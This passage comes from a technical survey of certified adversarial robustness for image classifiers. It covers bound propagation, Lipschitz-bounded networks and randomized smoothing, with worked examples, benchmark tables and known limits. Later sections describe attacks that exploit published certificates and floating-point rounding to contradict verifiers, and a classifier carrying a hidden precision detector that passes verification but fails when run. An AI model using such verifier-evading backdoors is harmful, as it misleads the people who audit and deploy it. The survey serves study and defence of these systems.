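where L_clean is the loss on the unaltered input. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0 while the budget grows to its full size, because training tends to become unstable if it starts with the full box.

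The first toy network shows how much these losses can differ. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y)), a standard choice for two classes. At the original input, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. At the true worst case, x = −0.5, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The interval bound on the margin is 0, so L_ver is 0.69. Training on L_ver would penalise this network for a weakness it doesn't have. The easiest way to reduce such penalties is to make the network respond less to its inputs in general, which also makes it less accurate.

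SABR, a method by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, uses a much smaller box. The program first runs an attack to find a harmful input. It then applies IBP to a box around that input whose size is only a fraction τ of the full one:

L_SABR = L_ver, calculated on a box of size τ · ε near the attacked input.

In the toy network, the attack finds x = −0.5. With τ = 0.2, the small box runs from −0.5 to −0.3. ReLU(x) is zero throughout this box and ReLU(x + 1) is at least 0.5, so the bound on y is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, the true worst-case value.

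MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, keeps the full box but mixes its loss with the loss from an attack, L_adv:

L_MTL-IBP = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

Setting the weight α to 1 gives plain IBP, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. This α is unrelated to the slopes in CROWN. At α = 0.1, the toy network's loss is 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.47, or about 0.50.

Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP guarantees that its training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With SABR, for example, a worse input could lie outside the small box. This does not weaken the final certificates, because a complete verifier checks the finished network over the whole allowed region. The verifier's bounds are much tighter than IBP's, so the network does not have to be provable by IBP alone.

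Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search and found that SABR was generally better when high clean accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when stronger guarantees were. Earlier comparisons had usually tested only one setting of each method, which made recent progress look larger than it was.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another approach uses the model's Lipschitz constant, so the proof takes almost no computation at the time of use. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The payment filter's score has an L of 2.236 in the L2 norm, and dividing the score of 0.9 by L gives the filter's exact radius, 0.40.

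For a network with several classes, the certified L2 radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, t. This narrows the gap by 2t but moves the list of scores a distance of only √2 · t. With scores of 2.0 and 1.3 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495.

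The formula needs a value for L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes the certified radius close to zero. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network has a large margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24. A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless L is known and small.

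To keep the product at 1, designers use layers with a constant of 1. If they only shrank the weights, ten layers that each scaled the signal by 0.9 would leave just 35% of it, and the margins would shrink too. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss by multiplying the input by a matrix W that rotates or reflects it, so every distance stays the same.

Training would normally spoil this property with its first update. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, therefore calculate W from another matrix V:

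W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. W stays orthogonal however training changes V, as long as V's columns are independent. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns the point (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both are at distance 5 from zero. Designers also replace ReLU because it can shorten a vector, as when it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). A common substitute, MaxMin, only sorts the numbers in each pair, so the length stays the same.

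In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead changed the training algorithm so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also replaced convolution, the usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring pixels, with plain shifts. They did this because they proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if it does no more than shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. These changes let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had 32 million or fewer.

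This approach does not work for ordinary attention layers, the core of transformers. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of its inputs, and the weights depend on products of those inputs, so a small change can shift the weights more when the inputs are larger. Suppose a very simple attention layer receives 0, R and −R, and all its parameters are 1. The first output then changes (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as the first input, which is 67 times as fast for R = 10 and 6,667 times as fast for R = 100. This ratio has no upper limit as R grows, so the layer has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

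Training has to widen the margins as well as keep L small, because a network whose scores are nearly equal has tiny certificates. One common loss penalises any training input whose margin is below √2 · L · ε, the margin needed to certify the target radius ε.

Another design, GloRo, adds an extra class that means "no certificate". The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. If the top two ordinary classes score 2.0 and 1.3, with L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the extra class scores 2.007 and is the model's output, because the certified radius of 0.495 is slightly smaller than ε. An operator could send such cases to a person.

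### Taking a vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier because it makes no assumptions about the classifier's internal structure. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f. To classify an input x, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, run f on the result, and repeat this many times with fresh noise. g predicts the class that f returns most often.

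If f returns the winning class with probability p, then no L2 change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the prediction of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof imagines the worst classifier that could have produced this vote. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share p of the original cloud, the one that gives it the smallest share of the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share after the shift is

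Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the winning class with at least 75% of the vote. At a shift of 0.64, its guaranteed share falls to 50%, and another class could tie with it. Some classifier with these vote shares does reach this worst case, so a larger radius can't be proved from the shares alone. For a linear classifier such as the payment filter, smoothing gives the exact radius, 0.40, for any value of σ.

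This formula assumes that a single rival gets all the remaining votes. With many classes that is often too pessimistic, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes. The full version of the theorem uses the runner-up's probability, q:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If the runner-up gets only 2% of the votes in the example, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.83.

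Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the operator has to estimate it from a sample, and this puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose that all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class. The true p could still be slightly below 1. If the operator accepts a 0.001 probability of a false certificate, the lowest p to allow for is the one that satisfies

p^100,000 = 0.001,

which gives p = 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the largest possible radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 with σ = 0.5. More samples help only slowly. A thousand unanimous copies would give about 2.5σ, and a million about 4.3σ.

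Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified, but the added noise also hides more of the image. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%. The base classifier must also classify noisy images correctly, which ordinary networks often do badly, so developers usually train it on noisy images.

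Smoothing, like a Lipschitz-bounded network, limits how fast the output can change with the input. Brau and colleagues point out that averaging over the noise gives Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The radius formula follows from that constant.

### Choosing a method of proof

The three families differ in what an operator must build, how much computation each decision takes, and how certain the result is. The first row of the table refers to verification with branch and bound.

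| Family | Guarantee | Cost for each input | Usual norm | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Certain, but the verifier may run out of time | From under a second to more than 1,000 seconds | L-infinity; other norms and boxes possible | Many layer types, but limited in size |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | Certain | One run of the network | L2 | Specially built layers, no ordinary attention |
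| Randomized smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | Often thousands of runs | L2, with Gaussian noise | Almost any classifier |

The entries for certainty assume exact arithmetic, which real computers do not provide.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that bound propagation takes too much time and memory to use on complex networks or on inputs with very many numbers. The software behind α,β-CROWN can process convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, but it may not prove anything useful about them, because the bounds loosen as they pass through more layers and the number of cases grows with the number of unstable neurons.

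The radii also cannot be compared directly, because the norms differ. An L2 certificate implies an L-infinity certificate with a much smaller radius, because an L-infinity attacker can change every number by the full radius at once. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the L2 radius has to be divided by √3,072, or about 55. The smoothing radius of 0.64 then covers L-infinity changes of only about 2.9/255, well short of the usual budget of 8/255. Bound propagation is therefore usually the better choice for an L-infinity requirement.

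The choice of method also depends on the operator's circumstances. A payment firm that has to decide within a fraction of a second could get a certified radius with every decision from a Lipschitz-bounded network, but it would have to train a new model. A hospital that bought its scan classifier may be unable to retrain it or see inside it. It could still apply smoothing if it can run the classifier thousands of times for each scan and the classifier tolerates noise. The certificate would cover only the result of the vote, so the hospital would have to use that result instead of the classifier's original answer.

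## Why does proven robustness lag behind measured robustness?

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best network classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack. Networks trained with interval bounds, the usual form of certified training, reach a certified accuracy of about 35%. SortNet, a 2022 design with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L-infinity norm, reaches about 40%. At the smaller budget of 2/255, interval-trained networks reach about 64%.

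These figures come from very different networks, so they exaggerate how much performance is lost by making robustness provable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows a closer comparison between pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. In each pair, the teacher network had ordinary adversarial training, and the student network had certified training with some guidance from the teacher. The student's figures are averages over six training runs.

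| CIFAR-10 result | Budget 8/255 | Budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no attack | 78.16% | 88.23% |
| Teacher, under AutoAttack | 41.62% | 73.26% |
| Student, no attack | 55.18% | 81.59% |
| Student, under AutoAttack | 36.40% | 70.62% |
| Student, with a proof | 35.05% | 64.43% |

At 8/255, the record network's accuracy under attack is 39 points higher than the student's certified accuracy. About 32 of those points are the gap between the record network and the teacher, both of which were trained only to resist attacks. The record network is much larger and was trained on synthetic images as well as real ones. Another 5 points are the gap between the teacher and the student under attack. Only 1.4 points are the gap between the student's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy.

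At 2/255, the student loses less than 3 points to the teacher under attack, but 6 points of its measured robustness remain unproved.

Other certified training methods show the same pattern. In figures that Lai and colleagues collected from earlier work, plain IBP training at 8/255 gives 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% with a proof, and SABR gives 35.7% and 35.3%. At 2/255, SABR's figures are 65.8% and 62.6%. A perfect verifier would therefore add almost nothing at the larger budget, where proven accuracy is low because the networks are not very robust.

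More computing time doesn't help much either. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the ranking of the best networks stayed the same.

### Networks that resist attacks but defeat the verifier

Adversarially trained networks have the opposite problem. De Palma gave a verifier up to 600 seconds for each of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of them, although the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 41.62% of the full test set. At 2/255, it proved the teacher robust on 1.2% of the 500 images.

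This doesn't show that the teacher is fragile, because its true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be close to 42% or far below it. Adversarial training does not penalise unstable neurons, and a network with many of them gives the verifier too many cases to check.

A smaller perturbation budget leaves fewer neurons whose state the verifier cannot determine. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the verifier proved the teacher robust on 17.4% of the 500 images at a budget of 1/255, and the student on 32.6%.

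### How training for a proof weakens a network

Interval bounds don't account for how values in a network depend on each other, so they can grow with every layer even when the true range does not. Suppose a layer turns two numbers a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying the layer twice returns the original a and b, so ten layers change nothing. But if a and b can each vary by ε, the interval calculation multiplies that range by √2 in every layer. After ten layers it gives 32ε, although the true range is still ε.

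This layer is orthogonal, so it is ideal for a Lipschitz certificate in the L2 norm, but it is close to the worst choice for interval bounds. Training on interval bounds therefore pushes a network away from such combinations, which lowers its accuracy. In De Palma's pairs, the student's accuracy without any attack is 23 points below the teacher's at 8/255 and about 7 points below at 2/255.

The growth of the intervals also makes it harder to use a network as large as the record one. Kaulen and colleagues tried networks with five, seven and nine layers at 2/255 and got very strong results from a wide seven-layer network, but their time limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured smaller networks. It is unknown how many of the 32 points a larger certified network with more data could recover.

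Researchers who trained networks on the linear bounds of CROWN generally got worse networks than those who trained on intervals, even though CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter on a trained network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2022) traced this to how the bounds respond when training changes the weights. Tight bounds can jump suddenly or depend on the weights in a complicated way, which makes them hard to minimise in small steps.

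A single ReLU neuron can show such a jump. A common rule gives CROWN's lower line a slope of 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. If the input lies between −0.50 and 0.49, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0. If training raises the upper limit to 0.51, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −0.50, a change that the gradient does not reflect beforehand. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

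Tighter bounds can sometimes help training, however. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, calculates the loss from a mixture of linear and interval bounds. Kaulen and colleagues tuned it carefully and obtained a certified accuracy of 60.94% at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for plain IBP. The best settings at 2/255 kept a substantial share of linear bounds in the mixture until the end of training, but at 8/255 that share had to fall almost to zero. Balauca and colleagues (2025) have also trained networks on tight bounds by smoothing out the jumps in the loss.

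### Certificates in a different norm

Lipschitz-bounded networks have much higher certified accuracies, but usually for comparatively small L2 budgets. Hu and colleagues report that their LipNeXt design, trained with synthetic images, reaches 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, close to the clean accuracy of the network that holds the record under L-infinity attack.

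On an image of 3,072 numbers, an L2 certificate needs a radius of (8/255) · √3,072 = 1.74 to cover the whole L-infinity budget of 8/255. That is about twelve times the certified radius of 0.14, which covers L-infinity changes of only up to 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. The smaller certificate does cover some changes that the L-infinity budget forbids, such as changing a single number by 36 levels, so neither guarantee implies the other.

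The two families can be compared at an L-infinity radius near 2/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at an L2 radius of 108/255, which covers every L-infinity change of up to 1.95/255. Interval-trained networks reach about 64% at 2/255, even though they are much smaller and use no synthetic images, so they are still the better choice for an L-infinity requirement.

Measured robustness also runs well ahead of proof for Lipschitz-bounded networks. Lai and colleagues attacked one of their networks, BRONet, at the same L2 budgets for which they had certified it:

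| L2 budget on CIFAR-10 | With a proof | Under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

Proven robustness probably lags because the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change anywhere in the input space. If they change only half that fast around a particular image, the certificate covers half the distance it could. This loss is small over short distances and adds up over longer ones. A stronger attack might close part of the gap between proven and measured robustness, but loose bounds could account for much of it in these networks.

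A larger BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. Even a better proof could not certify more than 21.0% accuracy for this model at 8/255.

### What the theorems rule out

Several theorems set limits on particular methods of proof. A small network shows where the trouble starts. The network

y = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

outputs the larger of its two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. Interval bounds give 2, because they combine the highest x₁ with the highest x₂ − x₁. Replacing the neuron with its best straight lines gives 1.5. Splitting the problem according to which input is larger gives the exact answer.

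A different network for the same function might be easier to bound, but a method that relaxes each neuron separately, for example by enclosing its graph between straight lines, still could not give exact bounds on every input box. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved this for every finite ReLU network that computes the function, in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

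Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on trained networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds possible for any method that treats neurons one at a time and does not split cases. These bounds closed little of the gap between the robustness measured by attacks and the robustness that could be proven. Branch and bound can improve on them by splitting cases, as in the small example, but it needs many more calculations.

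Interval analysis has a stricter limit. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies even three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. However, their earlier paper, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), showed that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as close to the true range as one likes.

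The two results are compatible because the first concerns exact proofs for a given network, while the second allows a small error and a specially built network. So the theorems do not show that 35% is an upper limit for CIFAR-10, though the specially built network might be enormous, and training might never find it.

For randomized smoothing, the obstacle is the number of values in the input. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest L2 radius that smoothing can certify is about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, σ. Covering the L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74, so even if every noisy copy gets the same class, σ has to be at least 0.46 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If 90% of the copies get the winning class, σ has to be 1.36, which is more than the range from black to white.

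Changing the noise distribution cannot remove this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify L∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that the noise needed for a fixed L-infinity budget grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of input values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so it needs about seven times as much noise. Two other papers from 2020, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, reached similar conclusions. These results assume that the certificate relies only on the vote shares and must hold for any base classifier. A method that used more information about the classifier could do better.

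### Years of progress, mostly at small budgets

The automated search by Kaulen and colleagues helps show how much of the remaining gap is due to poor tuning. They gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark and kept the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both kinds of accuracy. The table gives one network from each front, with the year its method appeared.

| Method | Clean and certified accuracy at 8/255 | Clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 |
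|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 50.98% and 35.35% | 69.18% and 55.99% |
| SABR (2022) | 54.93% and 34.96% | 80.15% and 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 54.18% and 35.27% | 79.87% and 64.54% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the newer methods beat plain IBP by more than 8 points of certified accuracy and about 11 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, they gain a few points of clean accuracy but no certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled, with older methods still among the best.

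Even these figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field that they call "clearly problematic". A search over hundreds of runs will favour settings that happen to suit those images. When they repeated the search using a fifth of the training images for validation, the networks did worse on the test set. At 2/255, every validation-tuned front was below its test-tuned counterpart. Some of the loss may come from training on fewer images, but a supervisor should still ask which images an operator used for tuning.

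Proven robustness has not lagged on handwritten digits. Plain IBP reaches a certified accuracy of 94.00% there with a budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept about 89% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Digits are mostly black and white, so their strokes stay recognisable even after large changes. Small photographs have much less contrast, so they can tolerate only smaller changes.

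### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma's students were an attempt to combine the teacher's better features with a network that a verifier can handle. The features are the numbers that enter the network's last layer. During training, the student minimises an ordinary certified loss plus a penalty for features that differ from the teacher's. Ideally the penalty would use the worst difference over all allowed changes x′ to the input x:

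max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h_T(x)‖².

Here h gives the student's features and h_T gives the teacher's. This maximum is as hard to calculate as the worst-case loss, so De Palma mixes an attack with interval bounds. For example, if one of the teacher's features is 1.0, the student's value might be 0.8 on the attacked input, with interval bounds of 0.2 and 1.6. With a weight of 0.1 on the bounds, the mixed values are 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.88. The penalty uses 0.74 because it is further from 1.0, which gives (1.0 − 0.74)², or about 0.07.

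At 2/255, the teacher's guidance raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but certified accuracy rose only from 34.89% to 35.05%, which was within the variation between training runs. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size.

Careful tuning can give a similar benefit. One of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks reached 64.11% certified and 81.96% clean accuracy at 2/255 without a teacher. The two studies used different verifiers and tuning procedures, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes a large effect from this kind of teaching unlikely.

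Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher differently. Their student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. The teacher sees the unaltered image and the student sees an attacked version. The loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on attacked x) + α · L_ver,

where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, L_ver is the interval-based loss and α sets the balance between them. For the student, the KL term is equivalent to adversarial training with softer labels. If the teacher considers an image 70% likely to be a cat and 20% likely to be a dog, the student learns those proportions instead of "cat" alone.

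This method separates the teacher's guidance from the interval bounds. In a common set-up, its certified accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher than that of feature matching. That is the largest difference across the comparisons, so it shouldn't be read as a typical gain.

### Larger networks and more data

For Lipschitz-bounded networks, size and data have brought clearer gains. Adding synthetic images to the training data raises the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters from 43.3% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10, at an L2 radius of 108/255. As in adversarial training, the extra images reduce overfitting.

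Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at an L2 radius of 1. They kept the network at 32 layers and widened it from 64 million to about a billion parameters. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, gaining between 1.6 and 2.0 points with each doubling of the parameters. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain even though it doubled the parameters.

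On all 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A separate network trained for a radius of 1 reaches 22.4%, 8 points more than an older design with 51 million parameters. But at 36/255, a BRONet with only 86 million parameters reaches 40.7% when trained with two million synthetic images. LipNeXt had no synthetic images, so better data can apparently make up for much of the difference in size.

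A low Lipschitz constant also restricts what a network can learn. Lai and colleagues argue that such a network cannot give every training image a wide margin, because its scores can change only slowly from one image to the next. They therefore designed a loss that concentrates training on images whose margins are still narrow. It multiplies each image's loss by (1 − p)⁵, where p is an adjusted probability of the correct class. The factor is 0.03 when p is 0.5 and 0.00001 when p is 0.9. On ImageNet, this change alone raised an existing design's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

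These radii are still tiny in L-infinity terms. On an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, an L2 radius of 1 guarantees robustness to changes of up to 0.66/255 in every value. Covering the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 would take an L2 radius of 6.1.

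## What does a robustness certificate leave unproven?

Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which testers can identify because the test images have labels. A live decision has no label, so an operator who gets a certificate with it learns only that the answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a proof of correctness would need the true answer at the moment of the decision, and that no current method comes close to this.

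Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and a verifier proves 45 of those answers stable. The verifier might also prove 4 of the 10 wrong answers stable. Certified accuracy counts only the correct answers, so it is 45%, but an operator using the model would see 49 certificates, with nothing to show which 4 belong to wrong answers.

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives this useless classifier a certified radius of 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.34, at every input.

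Cullen and colleagues expect low accuracy to expose such a classifier. It does when the classes are about equally common, but fraud is rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a filter that never flags anything classifies 99% of them correctly, and no change to the input alters its output, so its certified accuracy is also 99%. A fraud filter's certified accuracy therefore means little unless the operator also reports it for fraudulent payments alone.

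### Certificates on attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model assigns to a different class. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but if an attacker has already changed the model's answer, the nearest input with a different class may be a correctly classified one.

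This can happen with the payment filter, which flags a payment when 2a − b − 0.5 is above zero. The fraudulent payment at (1, 0.6) has an L2 radius of 0.40. Suppose the fraudster moves it to (0.5, 1.1), a distance of 0.71. The score is now −0.6, so the filter clears the payment, and this wrong answer has a certified radius of 0.6/2.236, or 0.27. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) used large changes to create adversarial examples that still had valid certificates.

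Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. They accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker cannot go beyond the certified radius, but add that the prediction may still be wrong.

This concession matters more than they suggest, because the distance from the original input to the altered one is the same as the distance back. A successful attack must therefore move the input further than the certified radius of the altered input. Suppose the firm knows that a fraudster can move a payment by at most 0.25, and a payment arrives with a certified radius of 0.27. Even if someone tampered with the payment, the original must lie within that radius, so the filter would have given it the same answer. The altered payment at (0.5, 1.1) is no exception, since the fraudster had to move it by 0.71.

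If the budget is known, a large enough certificate rules out a successful attack. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because the model may have been wrong about the original input too. The budget is also an assumption that the certificate cannot prove. The payment firm would need some other control to enforce it, such as comparing the stated amount with the bank's own record. The budget may not limit an attacker who makes a different kind of change, such as rotating an image.

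Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other security measures. They call this security theatre. The risk is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees rather than with a study of how operators read certificates.

### Can published certificates help an attacker?

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses certificates to find smaller harmful changes. While the input still has its original class, its certificate gives a region in which no change can alter that class, so the attack steps beyond it. Once the class has changed, the altered input's certificate gives a distance the attack can move back towards the original while keeping the new class.

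In the payment example, the fraudster could move the altered payment from (0.5, 1.1) back toward the original by the certified distance of 0.27, to about (0.69, 0.91). The filter would still clear it, and it would be only 0.44 from the original instead of 0.71. The smallest change that could get the payment cleared is 0.40.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median size of a successful change was 0.83 with this attack and 0.92 with projected gradient descent. The new attack succeeded on 91% of images, compared with 92% for projected gradient descent, and took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on 63% of images, compared with 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the larger gap between the ImageNet medians may come from the new attack failing on harder images.

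These results show that certificates are useful to an attacker, but they don't show that publishing them gives the attacker much help. The attacker in the main experiments knew the noise level, σ, and could calculate gradients through the smoothed model, which is enough access to work out the certificates without the operator. Publication matters more when an outsider sees only the system's responses. For that case, Cullen and colleagues advise operators to return only the class, because anyone who has the vote shares and σ can reconstruct the radius. They left the effectiveness of this measure to future work.

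The attack doesn't break any certificate, since every successful change lies outside the certified radius of the original input. If an attacker can only make changes smaller than that radius, knowing the radius doesn't help. A public list of radii could still show a fraudster which payments are easiest to alter. An operator can avoid this by publishing only the share of a test set that is certified and giving the individual radii to a supervisor in confidence.

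### The verified network and the running network

Verifiers usually analyze a network as if computers calculated with exact numbers. Real computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits gets 0 for 1,000 + 4 − 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, but it gets 4 for 1,000 − 1,000 + 4.

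Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to contradict a complete verifier. They took 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs that the verifier had proved robust, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then found the allowed change that left the smallest margin and added tiny random changes to it, so that rounding might change the network's answer. They tested five ways of running the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network changed its answer within the region that the verifier had declared safe. The least precise of the five methods produced 32 of the 82.

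Jia and Rinard adjusted the images to lie at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so this is not the failure rate of ordinary certificates. CROWN, whose looser bounds leave more room for error, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened versions. Jia and Rinard warn that a small safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, gives no guarantee, and they fooled CROWN too once they could design the network themselves.

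The same problem affects the annual verification competition. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that in 2025 the same verification could give different results on different hardware because of floating-point errors. The organisers' report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), describes counterexamples whose network outputs were missing or differed from those of the reference software. The organisers ignored any outputs supplied and recalculated them from the inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) attributes such differences partly to the standard file format for networks, which does not fix the order of arithmetic operations.

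For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules by running every claimed counterexample with fixed software versions and checking its input against the exact limits. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not treat the result as refuting another tool's proof. They acknowledge that whether such borderline cases are valid depends on the implementation.

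A dishonest supplier could exploit these differences. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a detector inside a digit classifier. The detector calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Depending on the result, the network either works normally (98.11% accuracy) or gives wrong answers (0.11% accuracy). Another version responds to the order of additions. On one graphics processor set-up, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

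Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including β-CROWN, on 100 images. All ten failed on the network that detects precision and on the hardest of the networks that detect order, though none of the study's eight environments triggered the second network's hidden behaviour. Honestly trained networks have no such detectors, so the study doesn't suggest that most certificates are false, but it matters to a hospital that buys both a network and its certificate from a supplier.

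A verifier can avoid the problem if the network always runs with the same precision, rounding and order of operations, and the verifier uses them too. Szász and colleagues think a sound check would take too much computation to be practical without such strong assumptions. Jia and Rinard suggest instead rounding the network's numbers to steps coarse enough to remove any differences between implementations.

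### The same training, different certificates

A certificate covers only the network that the verifier examined, and a retrained network may be much easier or harder to certify. To test this, Le and Cao trained ten small networks on each of two data sets, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in a training run. The data sets were MNIST and a collection of photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks sort by whether they show frost. For each network, the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

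| Data set and L-infinity budget | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
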